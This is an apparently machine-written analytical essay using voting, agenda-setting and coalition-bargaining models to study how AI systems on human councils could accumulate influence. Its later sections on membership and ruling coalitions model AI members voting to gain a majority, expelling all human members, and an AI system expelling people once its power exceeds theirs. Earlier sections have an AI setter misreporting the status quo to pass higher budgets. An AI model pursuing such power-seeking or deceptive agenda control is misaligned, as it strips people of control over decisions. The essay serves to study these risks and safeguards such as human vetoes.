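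These results assume that the setter knows what everyone wants and that everyone reasons correctly about several future votes. Real councils often won't meet these assumptions. It isn't obvious who would benefit when they don't, because myopic people would also move the council from D to A in this example.

### What limits a setter

In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) warns that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Its predictions depend on the rules, what the setter and voters want, whether voters look ahead, and who knows what. A council can change some of these factors.

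The group can let people make rival proposals. If person 3 can propose 3 against the AI system's 6, the proposal of 3 wins by four votes to one. But the order of proposals matters. Ali and colleagues cite a model of spending on local projects in which proposers take turns and the last one effectively decides everything, so a right to propose may give people little power if the AI system always goes last.

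Amendments can work just as well in the hospital example. All five people would vote to replace 6 with 5, four would then vote to replace 5 with 4, and three would vote to replace 4 with 3. But if the status quo were 4, the AI system would keep the hospital off the agenda and the council would have no proposal to amend, so people also need the right to put a question on the agenda themselves.

Better information helps if people are wrong about the alternatives. Suppose the status quo is 2, but the AI system reports it as 0. Person 3 would then accept 6, although she would accept no more than 4 if she knew the real status quo. A separate estimate of what happens if the proposal fails would prevent this. However, the five people in the original example knew everything relevant and still ended up with 6, so information can't replace the right to make proposals.

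Repeated votes can help either person 3 or the system, depending on the status quo. If the council votes on the hospital every year and the status quo always returns to 0, person 3 loses nothing by refusing 6, and she may get a better offer the next year. But if spending stays at whatever level last passed, the system only has to get 6 passed once, because it can then keep the question off the agenda.

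The setter may also be able to make another proposal after losing a vote. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their analysis to uncertain turnout and to a setter who exploits a series of elections. A system that doesn't know what the people will accept could start at 10 and lower its offer until one passes. If people foresee this, they have a reason to reject offers they would otherwise accept.

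Ali and colleagues report that other researchers have found that a setter has much less power when the group can reconsider its decision without limit, because voters must then consider their position in every later round. A setter therefore prefers a moderate number of votes followed by a firm deadline, and has a reason to invent one. If an AI system sets both the timetable and the proposals, the council should check whether its deadlines are real.

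### AI mediators

Control over proposals can also help people agree. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) models an AI mediator that writes compromise texts for a group to unite around, for example when a community drafts a constitution.

Each member has an ideal text, and the model measures how far any other text is from it. Each member starts as a coalition of one. In each round, the mediator picks two coalitions and suggests a text between their positions, closer to the larger coalition's. Members accept the suggestion if it is closer to their ideal than the status quo is, and those who accept form a new coalition. In some versions, members may also accept texts that are further away, or can leave their coalition only if enough of its other members agree. The process stops when one coalition contains a majority.

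Briman and colleagues simulated groups of 10 to 1,000 members. The language model GPT-3.5 wrote both the members' ideal texts, sentences of up to 15 words about dealing with global warming, and the compromises. In the main method, it produced ten candidates for each compromise, and a program chose the one closest in meaning to the weighted average of the two coalitions' positions.

| How the mediator made suggestions | Average number of rounds |
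|---|---|
| Best of ten sentences, three different prompts | 4.8 to 5.5 |
| One sentence | 7.5 |
| A random sentence | 41.8 |

Larger groups needed more rounds to reach a majority. When members strictly followed their own preferences and needed their coalition's approval to leave, some groups still had no majority after 10,000 rounds. However, requiring approval produced compromises closer to what members wanted.

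The simulations show that the procedure can work, but no people took part, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond. The same numerical measure of meaning guided the mediator's choices and determined the members' votes, so a mediator that did well on the measure was bound to win support. The mediator also knew every member's ideal text, and no member tried to mislead it.

Under this procedure, even a neutral mediator has considerable influence over the hospital budget. Suppose it always proposes the exact weighted average. If it starts with people 2 and 3 and then adds person 4, the majority forms around 3. If it starts with people 4 and 5 and then adds person 3, the majority forms around 4. If it starts with people 1 and 2 and then adds person 3, the majority forms around 2, provided that person 1 accepts when indifferent. The process stops at the first majority, so the people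 the mediator approaches first have more influence.

A mediator biased toward 10 could do even better. Members compare each suggestion with the status quo rather than with their current coalition's position, so people 3, 4 and 5 would unite around 6, just as they accepted the single offer. The council could reduce this risk by letting people propose competing texts before the final vote and running the mediator several times with different starting pairs.

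### An experiment with mixed groups

AI systems may also influence what a group settles on even when they have no special role. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, using a game for groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, participants were paired at random and each wrote one sentence describing the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money for closer matches. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many.

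The agents ran on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The final column below gives the average similarity of the sentences in the last round, where 1 means they were all identical in meaning.

| Share of AI agents | People | AI agents | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, a larger number hindered agreement, and a large majority of agents produced strong agreement again. But the group used words such as "triangle" and "square" with eighteen agents, rather than the "rabbit" and "sit" it used with three. When agents made up at least one-third of the group, people moved towards the agents' initial wording more than agents moved towards people's. People were also less happy with the final description when agents were a large majority.

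The agents had influence partly because they described the shape in much the same way from the start and changed their wording less than people did. When Chen and colleagues replaced the eight agents with ones running on a smaller model, whose wording was less consistent, final similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

No agent controlled what anyone else could write, so this was not agenda power. It is also poor evidence of persuasion, since participants exchanged descriptions rather than arguments. Chen and colleagues favour conformity as the explanation. In a questionnaire, people were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI agent had written it, but more willing if it was close to what the whole group was writing. Coordination could also explain much of the result. The game paid people to match their partners, so someone might write "triangle" for a shape they still thought looked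 like a rabbit.

Judging by the participant numbers, the experiment had only one group for each share of agents, so some of the differences could be peculiar to those groups. Pressure to conform appeared to grow with the share of agents, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the group with the most agents had only six people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI agents can shift a group's shared language than that the shift happens at any particular share. Such a shift could affect the council before a vote, when members are still deciding how to describe a problem and which solutions to consider.

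### Measuring the outcomes a member can reach

Basteck and Lojkine's measure can detect agenda control that counting coalitions does not. It uses a member's menu, which is the set of outcomes that can result when that member's preferences vary and everyone else's stay the same. In a yes-or-no vote, only a pivotal member's menu contains two outcomes, so the expected size of a menu is one plus the probability of being pivotal. For each of the council's nine independent members, that is about 1.27.

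The hospital budget has more than two possible outcomes. The next table lists the menus when the status quo is 0, each person's favourite is a whole number, and indifferent people accept.

| Member | Menu with open proposals | Menu with the AI system's single offer |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 or 2 | 3, 4 | 6, 8 |
| Person 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 6, 8 |
| Person 4 or 5 | 2, 3 | 4, 6 |
| AI system | 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

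With open proposals, the AI system cannot affect the result. When it makes the only offer, it can bring about any of seven outcomes, although it still has no vote. Counting only the people's options would miss this change, because their menus stay the same size even though the levels on them are now much higher. The measure also captures the effect of the status quo, since the system's menu shrinks from seven outcomes to one as the status quo rises from 0 to 3.

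Basteck and Lojkine developed their measure for procedures in which nobody can gain by misrepresenting their preferences, but in the single-offer model people sometimes can. For example, Person 3 gets 6 but would prefer 4, which is also on her menu. If she could convince the AI system that she wanted 2, it would offer 4. The menus in the table therefore show what would happen if preferences really changed, and leave out what people could gain by misrepresenting them.

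Person 3's bluff works only if the system doesn't know what she really wants. An AI system that has read years of her messages and votes would be much harder to fool than a human chair who had to guess. A council that lets an AI system choose its proposals therefore has a reason to restrict what the system can learn about individual members. But a mediator needs much of the same information to find a good compromise.

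## Bargaining over who joins and who gets what

So far, the council has voted on questions where the result is the same for everyone, such as a hospital budget. Now suppose it has a prize to divide, such as grant money or computing time, and members can trade votes for a larger share. A majority can keep the whole prize for itself, so members care about who is in the winning coalition as well as whether a proposal passes.

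### Where bargaining power comes from

A member's share depends on its outside option (what it would have without a deal), its patience, and its chance to make proposals. Economists express patience as a discount factor, the fraction of the prize's value that remains after one round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, each round of delay reduces the prize's value by a tenth.

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment with a two-player game that shows how the three interact. Player 1 offers a division of 100 points. If player 2 refuses, player 2 makes a counteroffer. If that fails, player 1 makes a last offer, and if that fails too, both get nothing. Each delay multiplies player 1's points by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4, so player 1 is more patient.

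If both players care only about points, we can find the result by working backwards. In the last round, player 1 could take all 100 points, which are worth 36 to player 1 after two delays. In the second round, player 2 must offer 60 points to player 1, also worth 36 after one delay, and keeps 40, which are worth 16 to player 2. In the first round, player 1 only has to offer 16 points and keeps 84.

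If the players swapped discount factors, player 1 would keep only 64. If player 2 could walk away from the first offer with 30 points, player 1 would have to offer 30. Being able to walk away with 10 would not help player 2, who can already get 16 by continuing to bargain.

An AI agent's patience depends partly on its instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) analysed 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between agents running on language models. The patience an agent was prompted to show had the strongest influence on how the gains were divided, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation that the analysis could explain. The prompted patience need not match how much delay harms the person or firm the agent represents, so someone in a hurry can use an agent that bargains as if it had plenty of time. But bargaining took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark,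 and the delay used up between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gains.

### Why no division is safe

Suppose two people and one AI member divide a prize worth 1, and any two of them can pass a division. If all three take a third, the two people can do better by taking half each. The AI member can then offer person 2 0.6 and keep 0.4, which leaves both better off. Person 1, who now has nothing, can offer the AI member 0.5 and keep 0.5.

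This bargaining can go on forever. A division is in the core if no decisive coalition can switch to another division that all its members prefer. For a division to be in the core here, every pair of members would already need to hold the whole prize between them, because otherwise the pair could take the rest and share it. Adding up this condition for the three pairs counts each member's share twice, so twice the prize would have to be at least three times the prize. That is impossible, so the core is empty. The core is also empty in the nine-member council, where every group of five members would need to hold the whole prize.

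A veto changes this. If nothing can pass without the AI member, the only division in the core gives it everything, because if either person has a share, the other can offer to join the AI member for less. Under unanimity, every division of the full prize is in the core, because any change that gives one member more leaves another with less, and that member can refuse.

An empty core means that someone can always offer a majority a better deal. We can't predict from this which deal the members will reach, because that depends on who proposes and what happens after a refusal.

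### The Baron–Ferejohn solution

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of this kind of bargaining in 1989. In each round, a random draw picks one member to propose how to divide a prize. If a majority, counting the proposer, accepts the proposal, bargaining ends. Otherwise the prize loses some of its value and a new draw picks the next proposer. The usual solution assumes that members act the same way in every round, whatever happened before.

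With three equal members, let v be the share of the prize each expects at the start of a round, and let δ be the discount factor. A member who refuses an offer can expect δv from the next round, so a proposer can win a vote by offering δv to one other member and nothing to the third. Because the first proposal passes, the three expected shares add up to the whole prize, so v is 1/3 and the proposer keeps 1 − δ/3.

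Before the proposer is drawn, the three members have equal expected shares. After the draw, with a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer keeps 70 per cent, one partner gets 30 per cent, and the third member gets nothing.

In the original council of five, the proposer would keep 64 per cent and give 18 per cent to each of two partners. In the nine-member council, the proposer keeps 60 per cent and gives 10 per cent to each of four partners. The people together expect 5/9 of the prize, the same as their share under the Shapley–Shubik index.

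The model assumes that members ignore who excluded them last time. It also assumes that the winners honour their deal, although a real coalition might later vote to expel one of its partners.

### An AI member that proposes more often

Drafting proposals is easy for an AI system, so an AI member may make more than its share of them. Suppose the AI member in the group of three proposes 40 per cent of the time and each person 30 per cent, with a discount factor of 0.9. The AI member still gets no more than a third of the prize on average.

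If every proposer picked a partner by tossing a coin, the AI member would expect 40 per cent and each person 30 per cent. A person would have to offer the AI member 36 per cent for its vote, but the other person only 27 per cent. People would therefore prefer each other as partners, which would lower the AI member's expected share until a person could win either partner's vote with the same offer.

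Let a be the AI member's chance of proposing, and q the chance that a person who proposes picks it as a partner. When everyone expects a third, the AI member's share is

a(1 − δ/3) + (1 − a)qδ/3 = 1/3.

With these numbers, 0.28 + 0.18q must equal 0.333, so q is about 0.30. People include the AI member in only about 30 per cent of their proposals, which cancels its advantage.

This can only continue until people stop including the AI member at all. Setting q to zero gives a threshold of 1/(3 − δ), or about 48 per cent. Above it, the AI member expects

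a(1 − δ/2) / (1 − aδ/2).

| AI member proposes | People pick it as partner | Its expected share | Each person's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 98% | 33% | 33% |
| 33% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 40% | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| 60% | 0% | 45% | 27% |
| 80% | 0% | 69% | 16% |
| 100% | – | 100% | 0% |

Changing the chance of proposing between about 8 and 48 per cent does not affect anyone's expected share. An AI member that never proposes has an expected share of zero, even though it has a vote and joins every coalition, because it can gain nothing by refusing an offer. A sole proposer takes everything. Similarly, Ali and colleagues found that an agenda setter in their model can take the whole prize if there are at least three rounds of majority voting.

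The threshold also depends on patience. It is 40 per cent if each delay halves the prize, and it approaches 50 per cent as the loss from each delay shrinks to zero.

Real groups rarely choose proposers at random. *Orchestrating Organizational Politics* (2024) models members who compete for the right to propose by exerting effort, which may be harder for some than for others. If AI members can draft proposals with almost no effort, they might win the competition often enough to pass the threshold. A council could prevent this by limiting how many proposals each member makes.

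People also need to recognise which partner would accept a smaller share. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) notes that this is difficult even under fairly simple rules. In its example, three legislators have up to three rounds to divide a dollar. One of them lets the first proposer take all of it because she would expect to get nothing in the second round either. Nobody could know she would accept this without working through the later rounds.

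### When people cannot leave the AI member out

The AI member's extra proposals bring it no gain only because the two people can pass a division without it. Suppose it still proposes 40 per cent of the time, but every division needs its consent. People must then include it in all their proposals, and they compete with each other to be its partner. Its expected share V satisfies

V = 0.4 × (1 − 0.9(1 − V)/2) + 0.6 × 0.9V,

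which gives 79 per cent, with about 11 per cent for each person.

An AI system can have the power to block a division even without a formal veto. If the group is dividing computing time and only the AI system can run the computers, a division that it refuses to carry out may be worthless to the two people who passed it.

How much the council's AI bloc gets depends heavily on people's willingness to work together. Suppose the four AI members bargain as one, and all nine seats are equally likely to propose. A person who proposes can win by offering a share of the prize to the bloc or shares to the four other people. In equilibrium, both options require giving away the same amount, and the bloc expects 4/9 of the prize, equal to its share of the seats. The Shapley–Shubik index gave the same bloc 2/3 because it assumes a random order of joining. In this bargaining model, people choose their partners,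 and they leave the bloc out of 80 per cent of their proposals.

But a proposal can pass without the bloc only if all five people support it. If one of them refuses to join a coalition without AI members, every proposal needs the bloc, whose expected share rises from 44 to 87 per cent. Every person loses, including the one who refused, whose expected share falls from 11 per cent to less than 3 per cent.

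### People whom others took for AI

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested whether people treat a bargaining partner differently when they think it is an AI. People made every decision, but the screen labelled some of them "AI" to the other players.

The analysis covered 2,234 participants in 776 groups, which started with three players each. The players divided 12 points in each of ten rounds, keeping the same partners and labels throughout. They saw their opponents' labels but didn't know their own. They made proposals by moving to a cell on a grid, and had no other way to communicate. A division became final when at least two players stayed on the same cell for ten seconds. The value of a point fell steadily from about 25 pence at the start of a round to nothing after two minutes. The software picked one round at random to set each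 player's bonus.

The table shows results from groups that contained both labels.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player joined the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average payoff in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less. Godazgar and colleagues split this gap in two to separate exclusion from worse terms. The difference in how often players joined agreements, multiplied by the average payoff from joining, accounts for 29 per cent of the gap, and the difference in payoffs among those who joined accounts for the other 71 per cent. This split doesn't establish causes, because who joins an agreement is a result of the bargaining.

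The difference appeared from the first offer. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled AI made similar offers of 3.2 and 2.6 points. The payoff gap was nearly twice as large in groups with two "humans" and one "AI" as in groups with one "human" and two "AIs". The gap showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds.

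These results fit the Baron–Ferejohn model badly. In the model, proposers leave out everyone they don't need, but 58 per cent of the agreements in the experiment included all three players, and players labelled AI earned less even in these three-player agreements. Members who expect less are also attractive partners in the model because they accept smaller shares, but players labelled AI joined fewer agreements despite getting worse terms.

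One possible reason is that players gained very little by choosing "AI" partners. In two-player agreements, players who faced one opponent of each kind kept 5.37 points with an "AI" partner and 5.26 with a "human" one, a difference that could easily be chance. This comparison covers only the deals that players made, so it doesn't show what they would have earned with the other partner.

The experiment also tested whether people would be kinder to an AI that represented someone. Half the groups read that some players might be AI agents, and the rest read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. The payoff gap was £0.160 per round under the first description and £0.148 under the second. Godazgar and colleagues found little evidence that delegation reduced the gap, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small effect. If the result carries over to real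 delegation, a council member who sends an AI agent to bargain could lose part of her share just because the others know she sent one.

The study has several limits. All the participants came from one online panel in the United States, and real AI agents might bargain differently from people. About a third of those who joined a group dropped out of the final sample, and the study doesn't report whether this happened more often under one label. 9 per cent of participants said they had doubted that the "AI" players were AI systems. The experiment doesn't show why people offered less. They might have cared less about being fair to an AI, or expected it to accept less.

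The most useful finding for the council is that players can join winning coalitions about equally often and still get different shares. Counting only how often they joined would have shown a small gap between the labels and left out most of the difference in earnings.

### Bargaining with real AI agents

Fu and colleagues had people bargain in real time with an agent running on one of OpenAI's GPT models, using the three-round game described earlier. Some participants faced another person, some faced the AI agent, and some faced an AI agent whose earnings could go to another participant.

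People made more generous offers to a person than to the AI agent. Telling people that someone else might receive the agent's earnings did not significantly increase their offers, but it made those who received unfair offers from the agent more willing to accept them, and the two sides reached agreement sooner. Moving first was an advantage in all three conditions, and a larger one when people bargained with AI.

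In both experiments, people offered less to a supposed or real AI, and a human beneficiary didn't clearly change this. But having a beneficiary affected what people accepted in the game with the real agent, so delegation may affect how people respond to offers more than what they offer. The game has only two players, so nobody could form a coalition against the agent.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players. One player proposed a trade, and if both of the others accepted, the software picked one of them at random to complete it. Each participant played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash: an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate that acted without asking.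 Participants could refuse the help on any turn, and nobody could see whether the others had used it.

Groups that could use the delegate gained more in total than groups without AI in an earlier study, by about 8 per cent of the maximum possible gain. This result was significant on its own but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help. The adviser and coach had no clear effect. Trades that people proposed themselves also created more value in games with the delegate than in the other games. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the delegates' better offers spreading through the group. Participants still preferred the adviser, by 44 per cent to 19, because many wanted to keep control.

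Nobody in this game knew who was using AI. If disclosure leads people to offer less, as the experiment with labels suggests, the gains from using a delegate might shrink or go mostly to the other players. Testing this would require showing the labels in a game with real delegates. An earlier study of the same trading game, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), compared people and language models but never put both in one group.

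When everyone uses an agent, people with better agents may get better deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had Claude agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In parallel trial markets, some people had the stronger model, Opus 4.5, and others had the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. People rated the fairness of the deals almost identically whichever model had made them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, whereas the instructions about patience in the supply-chain study did, perhaps because those agents had to decide how long to hold out while the prize shrank.

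These deals were between two parties, and the participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents. But if people don't notice when a weaker agent costs them money, council members who delegate their bargaining to agents could end up with unequal shares without anyone objecting.

### Coalitions among language models

The Baron–Ferejohn model assumes that proposers correctly work out what others will accept. Language models don't always do this. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model play three representatives, each instructed to get the best result for its own group. One representative chose a single proposal, and all three voted on it. If it failed, every group received a fallback payment.

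In games where the groups' interests conflicted, GPT-4.1 behaved under majority rule much as the theory predicts. Fifteen of 24 proposals passed, and each made one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, a sensible proposer should offer a plan that all three groups prefer to the fallback. GPT-4.1 put such a plan to a vote in only two of 24 cases, and only those two passed.

A later experiment with the model Qwen3-Next-80B shows what went wrong. In one game under unanimity, the possible payments were these:

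| Plan | Proposer | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second group's request | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Proposer's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Alternative nobody proposed | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second representative voted no, and everyone received the fallback. The proposer could have received 57 by choosing the alternative, which was also better for the others than the fallback. Across 60 games, the representative at risk of a loss always asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups, but only six games ended with such a plan. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 did, though picking one of the four plans at random would have put such a plan to the vote about half the time.

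The study is small, and one model played every role in each experiment, so stronger models or mixed groups might do better. But it shows that someone who looked only at the votes would blame the wrong member. The second representative cast the vote that blocked the deal, but it had asked for a compromise that the proposer never put to a vote.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies a different problem, in which AI agents sort themselves into teams to answer questions. It models this as a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own team. A team's value is the average of its members' best scores on each of three skills, minus a penalty that grows with the team's size. Members share this value equally. A set of teams is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another team or work alone. The core also rules out moves by several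 agents together.

One theorem guarantees that a Nash-stable arrangement exists if agents can reliably tell which of two teams is better and every move that benefits the agent making it also raises the total value of all the teams. The models tested don't meet the first condition, because the differences in value between teams are often too small for them to detect. A second theorem therefore gives a minimum probability of stability, which depends mostly on how consistently agents answer the same question. For six agents, this minimum is about 35 per cent.

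They then ran 2,400 trials using six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. When agents only stated which team they preferred, 41.8 per cent of trials ended in a stable arrangement. Asking them to reason step by step raised the share to 58.4 per cent, and a prompt that took them through each team's skills and costs raised it to 73.2 per cent. Stability fell as groups grew, from 82.3 per cent with four agents to 57.2 per cent with ten.

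However, "stable" here means only that the agents said they didn't want to move, not that they couldn't gain by moving. Under the study's own formula, each of the six agents would get between 0.51 and 0.57 by working alone, at most 0.19 in any pair, and even less in a larger team. Yet the average team had about two members, so agents seem to have settled into teams they would have gained by leaving.

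The percentages also need independent confirmation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the same figures, 73.2 and 58.4 per cent, for a test with groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. That is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' results for different group sizes, including 64.8 per cent for eight agents.

Even if the figures are correct, a team game like this leaves out most of what makes coalitions powerful in a council. Agents have no votes, and one team can't impose a decision on another. The split is always equal, so an agent can't attract a partner by offering a larger share. The theory also assumes that agents report their preferences truthfully. A closer test would put two people and a real AI agent in a group, let any two of them divide a prize, and vary how often the agent proposes. If the Baron–Ferejohn model is right, raising the agent's chance of proposing from 33 to 40 per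 cent should lead people to exclude it more often and leave its average share unchanged.

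## Admitting and expelling members

In the bargaining models, the council's membership was fixed. If members can vote to admit or expel others, each admission or expulsion changes who votes on the next one. People who would be happy with four AI members may then have a reason to refuse them, because those four could help admit more.

### States and the coalitions that can change them

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2012) set out a general model of such decisions in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. It has four parts:

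- A finite list of states. Each state specifies who the members are and how they decide.
- Payoffs. Member i gets w_i(s) in each period that the group spends in state s.
- Decisive coalitions for each state, which can move the group to another state. Any two decisive coalitions in the same state must have a member in common.
- A discount factor δ, which measures patience as it did in the bargaining models.

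Very patient members get almost all their payoff from the state in which the group finally settles, so they compare only final states. A state is therefore stable if no decisive coalition in it prefers another stable state. From an unstable state, the group moves to a stable one that some decisive coalition prefers. If several stable states qualify, the group moves to one of them for which no decisive coalition prefers any of the others.

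This definition sounds circular, but it works if the moves that coalitions want never form a loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A. Without loops, there is at least one state that no decisive coalition wants to leave. That state is stable, and one can classify the others by working backwards from it.

Suppose the council has three possible states. A is the original council of five people. B adds the four AI members. C adds two more AI members, which gives them a majority of six to five. The payoffs below are invented, but any payoffs ranked in the same order would give the same result for very patient members.

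| State | Members | Votes to pass | Payoff to people 1 to 4 | Payoff to person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 people | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 people, 4 AI members | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 5 people, 6 AI members | 6 | 2 | 10 |

All five people prefer B to A. Four of them prefer A to C, but person 5 does best in C, perhaps because she runs the firm that maintains the systems. We also assume that the AI members vote for C over B and, once in C, vote to stay. It doesn't matter whether they want power or only follow instructions that favour a larger role for AI systems.

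Myopic people compare A only with B, so they admit the four AI members unanimously. The four AI members and person 5 then have the five votes they need to move to C. People 1 to 4 end up with 2 each, less than they had at the start, although they were outvoted only on the move to C.

Farsighted people start their reasoning from C, which is stable because its AI majority votes to stay there. B is unstable because five of its nine members prefer C. From A, the only other stable state the council could reach is C, and four of the five people prefer A. So A is stable, and the council refuses AI members even though every person would like to have them.

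This example illustrates two general conclusions Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin draw. First, an arrangement can survive because the alternatives that members prefer would not last. The council stays in A only because B is unstable. Second, a group may reject a change that would benefit everyone because it would lead to further changes.

### A veto that people can rely on

Now suppose that in B, any change of membership needs at least five votes, including those of at least three people. Person 5 and the AI members have only one human vote between them, so they can't move the council to C. This makes B stable, so the five people move there from A, admitting the AI members because the rule limits the AI members' power. If being on the council serves the AI members' goals, they should also want people to have this veto.

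A promise by the AI members not to vote for C would not have the same effect, because nothing stops them from breaking it after they join, and farsighted people know this beforehand.

The veto fails in the same way if it is easy to repeal. If any five of the nine members can change the voting rules, the AI members and person 5 can abolish the veto in one vote and move to C in the next. In the model, B without the veto is a fourth state, and B with the veto is unstable because it leads to that state. Repealing the veto must therefore require at least three human votes as well. Somebody must also be able to enforce the result if the AI members ignore it, which no voting rule can guarantee.

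A right to expel is harder to analyse. Suppose any three people can expel all the AI members, while any five of the nine members can admit new ones. People 1, 2 and 3 could then return the council to A, and person 5 and the AI members could move it to C. These two coalitions share no members, which violates an assumption of the model. The council's future would depend on which coalition called a vote first, and an AI member that can draft a motion in seconds would often be first.

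People could also admit fewer AI members. With three, the council has eight members and a proposal needs five votes. The AI members and person 5 have only four votes, so the council can stay in this state indefinitely. Adding a fourth AI member makes C reachable.

| People who would gain from an AI majority | Most AI members the council can safely admit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 or more | None |

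Each extra person who would gain reduces the safe number by two, because that person adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other. Three such people are a majority of the original council, so they could move towards C without help from AI members.

### How far ahead members look

Looking one step further can reverse the result. Suppose an AI majority, once in C, would expel all five people, and person 5 likes the resulting state, D, least. C is now unstable, because the six AI members prefer D and have the votes to get there. A farsighted person 5 therefore refuses to help the council move from B to C. That makes B stable, and the five people can safely move to it from A.

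| Situation | Final state if members are myopic | Final state if they are farsighted and patient |
|---|---|---|
| Only A, B and C are possible | C | A |
| People have a secure veto over membership changes in B | B | B |
| An AI majority would expel all the people | D | B |

In the last row, the danger of losing their seats protects the people, but only if person 5 recognises it. If she looks one step ahead and the others look three, B leads to C and then to D, so the other four should stay in A. Members therefore have to judge how far ahead their colleagues look as well as where each step leads. Of the three situations in the table, only the one with a veto has the same outcome whether members are myopic or farsighted, which is a strong practical argument for including a veto.

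Moon and Boudreaux warn that each step towards delegation may look reasonable on its own, as in the myopic column. Which column fits real groups better is an empirical question. Groups probably foresee the consequences better when a single vote would hand over the majority than when a council adds one system a year and nobody knows which addition will be the last safe one.

Patience matters separately from foresight. If the council moves to B for one period and then to C for good, people 1 to 4 receive an average of

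(1 − δ) × 8 + δ × 2 = 8 − 6δ,

counting later periods for less. This is more than the 5 they get in A if δ is below one half. Such impatient people would accept B even though they know that C comes next.

If B lasts for T periods before C arrives, they accept it whenever δ^T is below one half. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, seven years in B are enough, but a factor of 0.98 requires 35 years, the time between Britain's first two major extensions of the vote, in 1832 and 1867. Someone who voted for the first extension could have foreseen the second, disliked it, and still thought the first worthwhile.

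Members of real councils also leave. A person whose term ends in four years may care little about an AI majority that arrives in seven, even if the town will live with it for decades. The model uses the patience of the people who hold the votes, and longer terms or a referendum on new AI members could bring that closer to the town's.

The model further assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Suppose instead that person 1 knows only that each of the other four people has a probability p of gaining from C. If person 1 is very patient, B is worth accepting as long as the chance that at least one of them would gain is below one half:

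1 − (1 − p)^4 < 1/2.

This holds if p is below about 16 per cent. Even if each person on a council is probably loyal to the others, the council can still have good reason to refuse, because one disloyal person is enough.

That exception could also arise after the council votes on B, if the AI members or their supplier offer one person a paid position in return for a vote. The model fixes the payoffs for each state, so it leaves out such offers, but the earlier bargaining models suggest that they would be cheap. Any of the five people can supply the missing vote, and each knows that another may accept if they refuse. Requiring two or three human votes for C makes the outcome more expensive to buy.

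### Ruling coalitions without binding promises

The payoffs in A, B and C came from outside the model. An earlier paper by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, derives payoffs from the struggle for power. Each member has some amount of power, such as votes, soldiers or control over essential services. Any coalition with more than half of the current members' total power can expel the rest. Those who remain can then do the same to one another, and no promise to stop is binding. Each member wants to be in the final coalition and to have as large a share of its power as possible.

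Suppose two people have power 3 and 4, and an AI system has power 5. Any two of them together have more than half of the total power of 12, so they could expel the third. But the stronger of the remaining two would then have more than half of their combined power and could expel the weaker.

| Pair | Their total power | Who would then rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| People with 3 and 4 | 7 | Person with 4 |
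| Person with 3 and the AI system | 8 | AI system |
| Person with 4 and the AI system | 9 | AI system |

In each pair, the weaker member foresees this and refuses to join, so no one is expelled. The three don't need to trust or like one another. Each stays only because any smaller coalition would be worse for someone whose help that member would need to form it.

Now suppose the AI system's power grows as the two people rely on it for more of their work. Nothing changes while its power is 7 or less, because even at 7 it has only half of the total. Once its power exceeds 7, it has more than the two people combined and can expel both.

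| AI system's power | Its share of the total | Final coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | All three |
| 6 | 46% | All three |
| 6.9 | 49.6% | All three |
| 7.1 | 50.4% | AI system alone |

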